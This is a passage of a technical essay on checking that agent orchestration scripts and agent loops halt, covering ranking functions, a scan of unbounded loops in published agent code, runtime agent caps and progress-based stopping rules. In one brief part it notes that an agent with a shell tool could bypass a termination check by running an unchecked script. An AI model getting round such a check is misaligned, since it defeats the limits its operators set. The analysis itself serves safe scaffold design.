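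Both tools handle one loop at a time, but a script may contain several, or functions that call each other. *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs* (Medley and Manolios, 2026) handles these cases by combining a model with size-change termination. It uses ACL2s, a theorem prover that accepts a function only with a proof that it halts. The prover's built-in analysis splits the function into simple loops and applies the size-change test. If the analysis can't prove that one of these loops halts, the model proposes a ranking function for that loop alone. The prover checks it, and the analysis resumes with the result as a hint.

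One of their examples replaces (a, b) with (3a, 2b) while 0 < a < b. Both numbers grow, but the model found a rank that falls at each step: 3b/a, rounded down. Starting from (2, 9), the rank is 13, 9, 6, then 4, and the function stops at the next step because a is now larger than b.

Medley and Manolios collected 42 functions from a university course and past termination competitions, then combined them into new ones that the models could not have memorised. On one set of these combinations, the joint method solved 39% more problems than the best model alone and more than three times as many as the built-in analysis. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, often failed on a combination of two functions even when it could handle each separately. Explaining to the model how to split the problem didn't help much.

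The proof search is itself a loop that calls a model, so it needs its own limit. On hard problems, gpt-oss-120b sometimes filled its context window with guesses that differed only in one constant, such as 3121, 3122, and 3123. Medley and Manolios allowed thirty minutes per problem. If the search runs out of time, the scaffold has to reject the script.

### Two short scripts

The following script starts one subagent for each file in a fixed list:

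```
files = ["login.ts", "orders.ts", "users.ts"]
i = 0
while i < 3:
    print(agent("Find missing login checks in " + files[i]))
    i = i + 1
```

The return value of `agent` isn't known before the script runs, so the checker assumes it could be any text. The C benchmarks treat unknown inputs the same way, with a function that may return any integer. The rank 3 − i goes 3, 2, 1, 0 whatever the subagents reply, so the script passes the termination check, assuming every `agent` call returns. The proof also shows, before any subagent starts, that the script will start three.

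The next script repeats until a reviewer agent approves:

```
plan = agent("Write a migration plan")
while agent("Approve or revise? " + plan) != "approve":
    plan = agent("Improve this plan: " + plan)
```

The checker has to allow for a reviewer that answers "revise" every time, so no ranking function exists for the review loop. A sound checker will therefore reject every proposed function, including plausible ones such as "the number of remaining faults in the plan". *Lean4Agent* (2026) describes a way to verify workflows on the assumption that each model step can produce a result that meets its stated condition. Under that assumption, the reviewer can approve, so the loop can terminate but is not guaranteed to.

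The model can repair the script by adding a counter:

```
rounds = 5
plan = agent("Write a migration plan")
while rounds > 0 and agent("Approve or revise? " + plan) != "approve":
    plan = agent("Improve this plan: " + plan)
    rounds = rounds - 1
```

This version passes with `rounds` as the rank and starts at most 1 + 5 + 5 = 11 subagents. If the reviewer never approves, the loop ends before the last plan is reviewed, so the script should also report why it stopped.

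Li and colleagues have to forbid changes like this one because their task is to prove that a given program halts. An agent's scaffold can allow them, provided that it runs exactly the version that passed the termination check. This makes the problem much easier than it appears from the benchmarks. Most of Li and colleagues' failures involved complicated arithmetic, which an orchestration script rarely needs and which the model could rewrite.

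### What the benchmark programs leave out

The harder problems arise because agent scripts call outside services, handle errors, run tasks in parallel and depend on files. The benchmarks lack these features. Li and colleagues' programs are single C loops over numbers, and Medley and Manolios's functions have no side effects.

Outside calls are the simplest to handle. The checker can treat each reply as arbitrary, as above, and the scaffold can enforce a timeout.

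Exceptions can invalidate an otherwise good rank. Suppose a script retries a file when its subagent fails and removes the file from the queue only when the subagent succeeds. A checker that ignores errors would accept the queue's length as the rank, but the queue never gets shorter if the subagent fails every time.

Parallel tasks are easy to handle when they run over a fixed list, because the group ends when its slowest member does. They are harder when subagents can add work to a shared queue, because the checker must consider every order in which they might act. Files cause a similar problem. If a loop runs until `todo.txt` is empty, the checker can't determine the file's length from the script alone, because any subagent may edit the file. Lumer and Paul's subagents already write their results to a shared file. To stay sound, the checker must assume that such a file could contain anything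 after each call.

The greatest difficulty is that a subagent may write a new script. The proof that the parent's script halts assumes that each `Task` call returns, but whether it does depends on code that doesn't exist yet. Checking each new script is not enough, because every script could halt on its own and still start a subagent that writes another, without end. The scaffold also needs a value that decreases from parent to child, such as the remaining depth.

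The proofs could be combined if each parent divides its allowance of subagents among the ones it starts. Suppose the parent may use 500 subagents in total. Its script starts 40 and gives each an allowance of 11, for a maximum of 40 + 440 = 480. The scaffold would then accept a subagent's script only with a proof that it and everything below it start at most 11 agents in total, so the parent's limit can be proved before the later scripts are known.

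This works only if the model can't bypass the check. Lumer and Paul's parent agent has a general shell tool, so it could run an unchecked script. `Task` would therefore have to refuse any call that doesn't come from an approved script.

### What current systems check

No published system seems to require a checked halting proof before it runs a script that an agent wrote. *Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem* (2026) proposes to analyse generated scripts before they run, but to check whether their actions violate certain conditions rather than whether the scripts halt. Its example is a script that might pay more than a user's limit without asking for confirmation.

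Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes a widely available version of model-written orchestration in Claude Code. Claude writes a JavaScript program that starts subagents, and a separate runtime executes it. The language is much more restricted than Lumer and Paul's Python. The script itself can't access files or the shell, load modules, read the clock or generate random numbers. Anthropic imposes the last two restrictions so that a resumed run repeats the same steps, but they would also make a script easier to analyse.

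The runtime rejects scripts that try to load modules, and in some modes it asks the user for approval before running a script. None of the checks Anthropic lists tests whether a script will halt. The runtime limits each run to 1,000 agents, a cap that "prevents runaway loops". This cap applies to every script and requires no termination proof, but it can't stop a loop that starts no agents, and the documentation gives no time limit for the script. Each agent can also restart up to five times after stalling, so 1,000 agents could make up to 6,000 attempts if restarts don't count towards the cap.

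Since a cap already limits the number of agents, a proof would be useful mainly for showing beforehand whether a run will exceed it. Anthropic's sample script asks one agent to list the files in a folder, then starts a separate agent to audit each file. If the folder has 1,500 files, the runtime accepts the list, because a single call may have up to 4,096 items, but the run reaches the cap after 999 files. A check after the list is complete, but before any money is spent on audits, would show that the script needs 1,501 agents.

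A restricted language could provide much the same guarantee without a prover. It would allow only loops over a finished list and a "repeat at most n times" command, with no recursion. The Linux kernel is a partial precedent, because it runs small user programs, called BPF programs, only after a verifier has accepted them. Zingerman (2026) explains in *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* that the verifier works through loops one pass at a time, so nested loops can exceed its limit of one million instructions even when their bounds are modest. Programmers then have to rewrite ordinary C loops with special commands, which Zingerman hopes to make unnecessary. The rewriting would matter less for agent scripts, because a model does it.

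## Unbounded loops found in published agent code

A proof requirement can block a new script before it runs, but thousands of published agents never faced one. Hou and colleagues, who found the Bisheng loop described earlier, built a tool called IAL-SCAN to search published agents for loops without a reliable limit. They call the fault an "infinite agentic loop", though "unbounded" would be more accurate because most of these loops end as soon as the model gives a usable reply.

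### How IAL-SCAN searches

Searching for `while` would miss many agent loops, because frameworks let developers create loops without writing a loop statement. In LangGraph, for example, a developer can add one edge from the model to its tools and another from the tools back to the model, and the program then cycles between them.

IAL-SCAN first translates each project into a common representation that records functions, the constructs that control repetition, calls to models and tools, changes to stored data, limits and exits. IAL-SCAN includes descriptions of eight frameworks, so it uses the same kinds of record for a LangGraph edge, an AutoGen group chat and a plain `while` loop.

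Next, it joins the records into a dependence graph, whose edges show where control can pass. Some edges come from the code, and others, such as handoffs between agents, come from the framework. A feedback path, in which an output leads to another model or tool call, appears as a cycle.

IAL-SCAN finds the cycles by computing strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes where each node has a path to every other. It ignores exits and limits at this stage. It keeps a group only if the agent can reach it and going round the cycle repeats agent actions, costs money or makes stored data grow.

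The tool then classifies each cycle by what determines whether it continues: fixed code, model output, a tool result, outside state, an exception or a mixture of these. An exit that depends on model output doesn't count as a limit.

Finally, it checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. Framework defaults count, but a step cap elsewhere in the program or one that the developer has disabled doesn't. A model (GPT-5.5 in the main experiments) reads a short code extract for each remaining ambiguous candidate and may dismiss it, but can't add new candidates.

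IAL-SCAN looks for a few familiar devices, such as counters, timeouts and budgets, and reports cycles where it finds none that works. It doesn't construct a ranking function, so a loop it reports may still halt for a reason it doesn't check. The absence of a report doesn't prove that a loop halts either, partly because IAL-SCAN filters out some kinds of loop by their apparent purpose. For example, it filters out pagination loops, which fetch a list page by page and never end if the last page links to itself.

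### What the scan found

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-SCAN on 6,549 Python repositories from GitHub, containing 33.4 million lines of code. They chose applications with at least one star and excluded tutorials and the frameworks themselves. The analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the model's filtering left 74. Two of the researchers reviewed these independently, settled disagreements by discussion, and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. To confirm a failure, they had to find a repeating path with no strong limit, but did not have to observe an agent running forever.

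| Pattern | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Chats between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loops without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Feedback through runners, delegation or evaluators | 5 | 4 |

By definition, all 68 cases lack a strong limit. Hou and colleagues also list more specific, overlapping causes. In 28 cases a tool result can trigger another retry, in 26 the model decides when to stop, and in 23 an exit is missing.

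LangGraph accounts for 23 failures and AutoGen for 22. Hou and colleagues don't report how many of the 6,549 projects use each framework, so these counts don't show that either is riskier than the others. The LangGraph figure is surprising because LangGraph has a default step limit and IAL-SCAN accepts default limits. The NVIDIA loop below shows one way a loop can escape that limit.

In all six false alarms, the loop had a limit that was hard to see in the code. For example, one agent relied on a framework default of three iterations, and two workflows kept their counters outside the loop body.

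Nobody knows how many unbounded loops IAL-SCAN missed, so dividing 47 by 6,549 to get 0.7% doesn't give the share of agent projects that have one. Hou and colleagues looked for misses with two other methods, the Codex coding agent and direct questions to a model about each file. These flagged 239 further locations, of which the researchers confirmed seven as failures. They ran both methods only on the 264 projects where IAL-SCAN already had a candidate, so the other 6,285 were not checked for misses. Even within the 264, Codex reached its three-minute limit or an error in 75 projects, and the direct questions covered fewer than half the files.

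Using a model to filter the candidates also makes the count vary between runs. Three runs on the same 264 projects each found the same 340 candidates, but the model kept 74, 73 and 70 of them. Those included 68, 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed failures. The first run included all 68 only because the list of confirmed failures came from that run. The third run missed eight of them, about 12%.

The third run also reported ten loops that were not among the 68 confirmed ones. At most six of these can be the known false alarms, so at least four are candidates that the first run had dismissed. Hou and colleagues count every candidate outside the 68 as a false positive, but their manual review of the scan's results covered only the 74 from the first run. Other models did worse as filters, reporting between 41 and 54 of the 68.

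A developer checking a single project would probably do better to skip the filter. The 264 projects average 1.3 candidates each, and reading those takes less time than dealing with an agent that fails to stop. The filter is more useful to researchers who would otherwise have to read all 340 candidates.

### Trying to rank the Bisheng loop

The loop in Bisheng handles web searches through Kimi, Moonshot AI's model service. Without its formatting details, it is

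```
1   finish_reason = None
2   while finish_reason is None or finish_reason == "tool_calls":
3       result = model(messages)
4       reply = result.message
5       finish_reason = result.get("finish_reason")
6       for call in reply.tool_calls:
7           if call.name == "$web_search":
8               messages.append(reply)
9               messages.append(search_message(call))
10          else:
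11              break
12  return result
```

Line 1 makes sure the first pass happens. Line 3 sends the history to the model, and line 5 reads the reason the service gives for ending the reply. The inner loop goes through the tool calls. For a web search, lines 8 and 9 add the reply and a result message to the history. For any other tool, line 11 leaves the inner loop, and control returns to line 2.

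The first candidate for a rank, the finish reason, fails because the model can request a tool on every pass. If we assign 1 to the values that continue the loop and 0 to all others, the rank may stay at 1 forever. The finish reason has only a few possible values, but nothing in the code makes it move through them in one direction.

The room left in the context window looks like a better ranking function, because each search makes the history longer. It is valid on runs where every request is for one web search and the service rejects a history that is too long. The loop shown doesn't catch errors, so the rejection would end it.

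Two other kinds of pass break this argument. If the first call in a reply is for another tool, such as a calculator, line 11 runs before anything is added to the history. The finish reason is still "tool_calls", so line 3 sends the same messages again. The model may well ask for the calculator again, and the room left never changes. The `break` may have been meant to return the call to the surrounding agent, which could have run the calculator.

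The second case can occur without a tool call. If the service omits the finish reason, line 5 returns `None` and line 2 continues the loop. The program then discards the model's response, even if it was a complete answer in plain text, and sends the same request again.

*Use Kimi API's Internet Search Functionality*, a page in Kimi's documentation, has sample code with the same condition on line 2 and no cap. It handles unknown tools differently, adding every reply that contains tool calls to the history and answering a call for an unknown tool with an error message. This removes the calculator problem, though a missing finish reason would still cause a repeat. Kimi's guide to tool calls explains that the samples use a `while` loop because the model usually makes more than one call, often a search followed by a request to open the pages it found. This justifies a loop, but a cap of 20 passes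 would still leave room for those calls.

### When the remaining context is a valid rank

Two changes would make the room left for the history a ranking function for every run of the Bisheng loop. The program would have to add at least one token to the history on every pass that continues, and stop when the history no longer fits. Both conditions are easy to break by accident.

The room left in the context window can't be used to prove that a loop stops if the scaffold compacts the history, as Codex does, or truncates it. If a scaffold keeps only the last five messages, for example, each new message pushes out an old one, and the room left can stay roughly constant forever.

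A swallowed error breaks the second condition. Suppose that the code around the model call catches every error and tries again:

```
while not done:
    try:
        done = step(messages)
    except:
        pass
```

Once the history is too long, every request fails. The program ignores the failure and the history stays the same length, so the agent keeps looping without doing any work.

Even a valid rank based on context can give a very loose bound. In Kimi's sample output, one search adds 13,046 tokens to a 166-token prompt. If every search adds the same amount, the Kimi K3 model's one-million-token window holds 76 searches. The 77 requests that fit would send about 38 million input tokens, which cost $382 at the earlier example price of $0.01 per thousand. A 200,000-token window would hold 15 searches and allow about 1.6 million input tokens, or $16. A window five times the size therefore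 allows 24 times the spending. Kimi recommends K3 for web search because its large window avoids the "Input token length too long" error, but that error would also end this loop.

### A retry loop inside one step

Hou and colleagues found another loop in an NVIDIA project, a customer-service assistant built with LangGraph. In outline, it is

```
while true:
    reply = model(messages)
    if reply has no tool calls and no text:
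        messages = messages + ["Respond with a real output."]
    else:
        return reply
```

The loop protects users from an occasional empty reply, and one or two repeats will usually be enough, but nothing limits their number. If a faulty server between the assistant and the model removed the text from every reply, the loop would continue until something outside it failed.

Here the history does grow on every repeat, so the room left in the context window shrinks, but very slowly. If the corrective message takes 10 tokens and the prompt starts at 2,000, a window of 200,000 tokens allows 19,800 passes. The run would send about 2 billion input tokens in total, which would cost roughly $20,000 at the example price, and would take 11 hours at two seconds per call. The Bisheng loop adds far more to its history on each pass, so each request costs more but the run ends much sooner.

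LangGraph's own limit doesn't bound the retry loop, because it counts steps of the graph and the loop runs inside a single node. The framework counts one step no matter how many times the model returns an empty reply and the loop calls it again.

LangChain's tutorial *Build a Customer Support Bot* contains almost the same loop with the same corrective sentence, so NVIDIA's code probably derives from it. According to the tutorial, hitting the recursion limit just means that the agent didn't find an answer in the steps allowed. A reader could easily conclude from this that the limit protects the whole program.

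### Limits on inner and outer loops

A limit on an inner loop can likewise leave the loop around it uncovered. LiteRAG, another project in the survey, asks a model for a plan and has two nested loops. A simplified version is

```
ok = false
while not ok:
    while not ok:
        try:
            plan = parse(model(request))
            ok = true
        except:
            pass
    if rejected(plan):
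        ok = false
```

The inner loop repeats until the program can parse the reply, and the outer loop repeats until the plan passes a check. Neither has a limit. Suppose a developer limits the inner loop to three attempts, after which the program stops with an error. If every reply parses at the first attempt but every plan fails the check, the inner counter goes from 3 to 2, the outer loop starts again, and the counter returns to 3. The number of model calls can still grow without limit.

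The outer loop needs its own counter. If it allows four plans, the pair (plans left, attempts left) decreases lexicographically, and the program makes at most 4 × 3 = 12 model calls. A single counter for all calls would also work, as long as neither loop resets it.

Hou and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent with a turn limit does some work and an evaluator sends the work back. The turn limit makes each attempt end but doesn't limit the number of attempts.

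IAL-SCAN's search for cycles could become part of a halting proof if its graph included every path the program could take. Within each group of connected cycles, we would look for a whole-number counter that never falls below zero, that no edge raises, and that at least one edge lowers. A run can use the lowering edges only finitely many times, so we can delete them and look for cycles among the remaining edges. If repeating this removes every cycle, the program halts, assuming as usual that each call returns.

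For the repaired LiteRAG loops, we first delete the edge that starts a new plan and lowers the outer counter. We can't start with the inner counter because the outer loop resets it. Once the new-plan edge is gone, nothing resets the inner counter, so we can delete the inner loop's edge too, and no cycles are left. In NVIDIA's assistant, LangGraph's step counter falls only on edges between nodes. The retry loop has no such edge, so its cycle remains.

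When IAL-SCAN can't determine where a call leads, it records the uncertainty and adds no precise edge. This avoids false alarms, but the missing edge could complete a cycle. A termination proof would have to assume that the call might lead anywhere the framework permits.

### Workflows with a path to an exit

*Agentproof* includes a simpler check relevant to termination. The tool works backwards from a workflow's exits and flags every reachable step that has no path to an exit. The researchers tested it on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves and seeded with typical faults. The check found a brainstorming workflow in which agents took turns in a loop with no exit.

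A run that reaches a flagged step can't finish normally, so a warning is strong evidence of a fault, even if other branches of the workflow lead to an exit. Passing the check shows only potential termination, meaning that each step could lead to an exit. The Bisheng and NVIDIA loops would both pass, because the model can always give a reply that ends them.

*Agentproof* also lets a developer require one event to follow another within a set number of steps. One of its example rules requires a workflow that fetches personal data to anonymise it within three steps. The tool explores every path through the graph, so it would detect a loop that could delay the second event for too long. But the graph doesn't contain the program's counters, so a loop that always ends after two passes looks the same as one that never ends, and the tool would flag both.

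### Configuration files with no stated way to stop

Agents also depend on configuration files, which may set a limit that the code doesn't mention. In *λ_A*, Liu (2026) ran a lint tool, which checks files without running them, on 835 agent configurations from GitHub. The tool found at least one error in 786 (94.1%).

Liu calls these files "structurally incomplete", meaning that they lack something needed to build a complete term in the calculus. The 94.1% mostly reflects how developers divide information between files. CrewAI, the source of 441 of the files, expects developers to define tools in Python, so a CrewAI file with an empty tool list may still belong to a working agent. Other projects put the prompt in Python code or the model's name in an environment variable.

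The most common error was the lack of a `terminate` tool, in 483 files. Liu then revised the rule to take account of other ways to stop:

| What the revised check found | Files | Liu's label | Use in a halting proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| No way to stop | 88 | error | needs a limit from the code or a framework default |
| A step limit but no `terminate` tool | 95 | warning | the file already provides a counter |
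| A framework that handles stopping | 300 | information | depends on the framework's rule |

This order of severity is misleading for a halting proof. Liu gives the 95 files a warning because their agents may stop mid-task, but they are the only group whose files set a limit that could serve as a rank. The 300 files with the mildest label include AutoGen agents that stop when a message contains a certain phrase. If a model writes the messages, the phrase may never appear. Hou and colleagues found 14 agent-to-agent chats with no effective turn limit.

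A file's inclusion in the 88 also doesn't mean that its agent can run forever. Many agents don't use a `terminate` tool and stop when the model replies without a tool call. The framework may also impose a step cap that the file doesn't mention. In λ_A, every loop has a counter and halts with or without a `terminate` tool.

Liu tested the lint's precision, the share of its findings that are correct, on 50 findings outside CrewAI. In 27 cases the information was missing from both the configuration and the rest of the project, which gives a precision of 54%. The other 23 agents got it from Python code or environment variables. When the lint also analysed the Python code, it stopped flagging 22 of them, and precision rose to 96%. In a larger test with 175 samples, precision rose from 51% to 100%. But for the CrewAI files in that test, Liu judged the findings from general knowledge of the framework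 instead of inspecting each project, so the 100% partly reflects an assumption.

We can learn little about the 88 files from these figures. The 50 findings were 28 empty prompts, 14 missing step limits and 8 missing models, and none was a missing `terminate` tool. Liu estimates that the revised rule is wrong less than 5% of the time, compared with about 82% for the old one. But the 82% is the share of the 483 files that the revision moved out of the error category, and Liu doesn't describe a sample that supports the 5%.

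The step-limit findings are more relevant to halting. Ten of the 14 were correct, so those projects set no limit in the configuration or the code, although a framework default could still apply. (The full survey lists only one missing step limit as an error, so the sample presumably included warnings.)

Both tools have trouble finding limits stored elsewhere. Reading Python code removed nearly all of the lint's false alarms, and IAL-SCAN's false alarms came from defaults and counters outside the loops it examined. Frameworks are better placed to check because they have access to the limits that apply when the agent starts. Hou and colleagues propose that frameworks report uncovered cycles when they compile or run a workflow. That would catch a graph with no step limit, but LangGraph would also have to inspect the code inside its nodes to find a loop like NVIDIA's.

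## Stopping when measured progress ends

A counter is an easy way to bound a loop, but it ignores what the agent has produced. With a limit of six rounds, an agent that finished in round two can keep running until round six, while one that needs a seventh round is cut off. In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, Shrivastava (2026) tries to improve on this by stopping a loop when the meaning of its output no longer changes.

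The loop has two agents. A writer answers a question from a few supplied passages, a critic comments on the draft, and the writer revises it. After each revision, the scaffold checks four conditions in order and stops at the first that holds:

1. The critic's comment begins with "APPROVED".
2. The last two revisions both changed the meaning very little.
3. The draft's quality score did not rise.
4. The loop has reached its maximum number of rounds, which is six in the experiment.

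For the second condition, a small model turns each draft into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two drafts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so it is 0 when the embeddings point the same way. A change counts as small if the distance is below 0.06. For the third condition, a judge (another model call) rates the draft on four measures, such as faithfulness to the passages. The scaffold then combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 1.

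One question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. The three revisions had distances of 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop stopped at round 4 instead of round 6.

Shrivastava describes the rule as stopping only when the answer is no longer changing and no longer improving. In the published code, either condition is enough. The results fit the code, because the full rule stopped earlier than the distance condition alone, which couldn't happen if the rule required both conditions.

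### What the experiment found

Shrivastava generated six rounds of drafts for each of 60 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several passages. Every stopping rule ran on the same drafts, so differences between rules can't come from random variation in the drafts. Shrivastava used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to write, critique and judge the drafts.

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens, compared with six rounds | Change in score |
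|---|---|---|---|
| Always six rounds | 6.0 | – | – |
| Critic's approval | 6.0 | 0% | 0 |
| Small changes in meaning | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Always one round | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| All four conditions | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Best draft, chosen in hindsight | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

The distance condition saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality. But a plain cap of three rounds saved more, and keeping the first draft scored best of all the practical rules. The loop was not worth running on these questions, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer the distance condition to a lower cap. Shrivastava suggests long-form writing as a better test, since drafts there have more room to improve.

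The full rule used more than twice as many tokens as the baseline because it ran a judge in every round. The critic's approval never ended a run early. The hindsight result suggests that choosing the right draft matters more than stopping at the right time, though some of that gain is probably noise, because the highest of six noisy scores tends to be above their average even when all six drafts are equally good.

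### The theorem and the claim it replaced

Shrivastava proves that the loop halts within the maximum number of rounds, whatever the drafts contain. The proof uses only the fourth condition, so the ranking function is the number of rounds left, as with any step cap. Without that condition and the quality check, a writer that alternated between "yes" and "no" answers could keep the distance above 0.06 forever.

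An earlier version of the project included the stronger claim that each round of criticism and revision is a contraction. A contraction multiplies the distance between any two inputs by at most a fixed factor below 1, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeating a contraction always converges to a single point. If the factor were 0.5, a first distance of 0.144 would be followed by distances of at most 0.072, 0.036 and 0.018, and the second condition would certainly stop the loop.

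Shrivastava withdrew the claim because nobody has shown that a language model has such a factor, and because the same prompt can produce different drafts. Shrivastava replaced it with a conjecture that distances shrink on average. They did in the experiment, but they fell at every round in only about 5% of runs.

### The order gap

Guha, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems*, propose a different signal for agents that gather evidence. The agent keeps a graph of claims, conflicts and open questions. One operation, P, adds a piece of evidence e to the graph, and another, Q, tidies it by merging duplicates and resolving conflicts. The order gap for a state θ is the distance between the results of doing these in either order:

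Ω(θ; e) = ‖Q(P(θ, e)) − P(Q(θ), e)‖.

If the result is nearly the same whether the agent tidies before or after reading, the new evidence has probably changed little. The agent stops when the average gap between the two results over a window of recent steps falls below a threshold, or when it reaches a maximum number of steps.

Guha and colleagues illustrate this with a toy state consisting of confidence c and uncertainty u. A piece of evidence with relevance α raises c by α(1 − c), and tidying multiplies u by 0.9(1 − c), so the gap is 0.9α(1 − c)u. The state starts at c = 0.20 and u = 0.80, and five pieces of evidence arrive with relevance 0.05, 0.35, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05. With a window of two and a threshold of 0.025, the agent stops after the fourth piece, at a confidence of 0.718. The fifth would have raised confidence only to 0.732.

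The result depends on the order of the evidence. If two of the weak pieces come first, the gaps are 0.029 and 0.019, averaging 0.024. The agent then stops after two steps at a confidence of 0.278, before seeing either relevant piece. Guha and colleagues acknowledge a related failure, in which the gap stays near zero because the agent never finds the relevant evidence.

Their theorem concerns states close to a fixed point of Q. It gives the exact condition under which the gap, in a linear approximation, responds to every relevant direction of change, so a small gap isn't just an algebraic coincidence. They state that this result is local. It doesn't show that the agent ever gets near the fixed point or that the gap ever becomes small, so halting again depends on the maximum number of steps. The theory also assumes that Q is a contraction, which developers would have to verify for their own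 system and which the toy example doesn't satisfy. They report no experiment with a real agent.

### Progress on average

A quantity that usually shrinks can still support a termination proof if we know the probabilities. *Probabilistic Program Analysis with Martingales* (Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan, 2013) extends ranking functions to programs that make random choices by using ranking supermartingales, which may rise on some steps as long as they fall on average.

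In the version that Ferrer Fioriti and Hermanns (2015) give in *Probabilistic Termination*, Yₙ is the value after n steps. It is never negative, and the program has halted if it reaches 0. There must also be a fixed ε > 0 such that, whenever Yₙ > 0,

E(Yₙ₊₁ | the run so far) ≤ Yₙ − ε.

In words, the value must fall by at least ε in expectation from every state where the program is still running. The program then halts with probability 1, and its expected number of steps T satisfies

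E(T) ≤ Y₀/ε.

To see why, let pₖ be the probability that the program is still running after k steps. Each step lowers the expected value by at least ε times the probability that the program is still running, so

E(Yₙ) ≤ Y₀ − ε(p₀ + p₁ + … + pₙ₋₁).

The left side can't be negative, so the sum in brackets is at most Y₀/ε for every n. As n goes to infinity, that sum approaches the expected number of steps.

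Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan give the example of a race in which a tortoise starts 30 units ahead of a hare and moves 1 unit per step. On each step the hare either stays still or jumps a random distance between 0 and 10, with equal probability. No ordinary ranking function exists, because the hare might stay still forever. But the hare moves 2.5 units per step on average, so the tortoise's lead shrinks by an average of 1.5. The last jump can take the hare at most 9 units past the tortoise, so the lead plus 9 is never negative. It starts at 39, so the expected length of the race is at most 39/1.5 = 26 steps.

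Without the fixed ε, the expected time to stop can be infinite. A counter that starts at 10 and goes up or down by 1 with equal probability eventually goes below zero with probability 1, but its average fall is zero and the expected time is infinite. *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (2025) gives rules that can also prove that such programs halt with probability 1, by combining supermartingales with a second function that measures the distance to termination.

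### A loop that repairs failing tests

Suppose a coding agent starts with 12 failing tests. In each round the model edits the code and the scaffold reruns the tests. The number of failing tests is a natural candidate for Y. Suppose also that a round fixes one test with probability 0.5, breaks one with probability 0.1 and otherwise changes nothing. The expected fall is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the loop takes at most

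12/0.4 = 30

rounds in expectation. An average of 30 allows some much longer runs. Markov's inequality guarantees only that at most 10% of runs last 300 rounds or more.

The average number of rounds also doesn't determine the average bill, because total input grows quadratically with the number of rounds. If the first prompt is 2,000 tokens and each further round adds 1,500, as before, a run of 30 rounds sends about 0.7 million input tokens. If half the runs took 60 rounds and the other half took none, the average would still be 30 rounds, but the average input would be about 1.4 million tokens.

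*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of formula to a model that works with a program verifier. The work has four stages, and each attempt completes the current stage with probability δ. The number of stages left falls by δ on average with each attempt, so the expected number of attempts is 4/δ, or 8 if δ is 0.5. The paper reports that more than 90,000 trials matched this formula, but the trials were random draws from the same assumed probabilities. The trials therefore confirm the arithmetic but don't test whether any real model has a constant δ.

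Evidence from real models suggests that repair attempts become less likely to succeed as they accumulate. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave models up to four chances to repair programs that had failed their tests. Llama 3.1 8B initially failed 54 of 164 problems. Arimbur's percentages imply that its first repair solved 10 of the 54, the second 4 of the remaining 44, the third 1 of 40, and the fourth 1 of 39. Adnan (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, reports that most models lose 60–80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts. Part of the decline is a selection effect, because the easy problems are solved first.

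### Why logs do not establish the condition

Estimating ε from the average progress in old runs can give the wrong running time if some runs are stuck. Suppose that 90% of runs fix all 12 tests in the first round and the other 10% never fix any. The number of failing tests falls by an average of 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 in the first round, so the formula gives an expected running time of 12/10.8, or about 1.1 rounds. The true expected running time is infinite, because one run in ten never ends.

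The formula fails because its condition must hold in every state where the loop is still running, and in a stuck run the expected fall is 0, however fast the other runs finish.

Averaging over all rounds also hides the problem. If the logs come from 100 runs with a cap of 20 rounds, they contain 90 + 10 × 20 = 290 rounds and 1,080 repaired tests. That is 3.7 tests per round, and the average run lasts only 2.9 rounds. With a cap of 200, the average run would last 20.9 rounds. An average run length that keeps growing with the cap is a sign that some runs are stuck.

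Grouping the logs by state would be the right approach, but an agent's state includes its whole history, so almost no state occurs twice. Collecting more data can't rule out that some runs get stuck. If none of 300 runs got stuck, the true share of stuck runs could still be as high as about 1% at the 95% confidence level, and any share above zero makes the expected time to stop infinite.

The estimate also applies only to the model and tasks that produced the logs. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation* (2026), which tested models on SAP's programming language, GPT-5 raised its success rate from 19% to 53% within two rounds of compiler feedback, while Codestral-22B stayed at 0% in every round. Replacing GPT-5 with Codestral-22B would remove the basis for the proof, even if the developer's code stayed the same. *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System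 Building* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically edited files only in the first round of repair and then just rechecked them, so a large fall in the first round would be little help in predicting later ones.

Hostile inputs are worse because an attacker chooses the state instead of drawing it at random. An attacker who can contribute tests to the project could add one that requires 1 to equal 2. No legitimate repair makes it pass, so once the other tests pass, the expected fall in the value is 0. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan exclude choices that have no known probability. Ferrer Fioriti and Hermanns allow them, but require the value to fall on average whichever choice is made. If we treat each reply from the model as such a choice, no random choices remain to average over, and we need an ordinary ranking function again.

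### Enforcing the fall

The scaffold can instead refuse to continue unless the measured value has fallen:

```
best = count_failing_tests()
while best > 0:
    apply(model(history))
    now = count_failing_tests()
    if now >= best:
        return "stopped: no progress"
    best = now
return "all tests pass"
```

Here `best` is a natural number that falls on every pass after which the loop continues, so a run that starts with 12 failing tests makes at most 12 passes. This bound holds for any model, task or attacker, given the usual timeouts. The check resembles the run-time size-change monitor, but it compares one number between passes of a loop.

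Shrivastava's third condition is close to this kind of check because it ends the loop unless the quality score rises. But a score on a continuous scale could rise forever, from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 and so on. Requiring a gain of at least 0.01 each time would limit the loop to about 100 further rounds.

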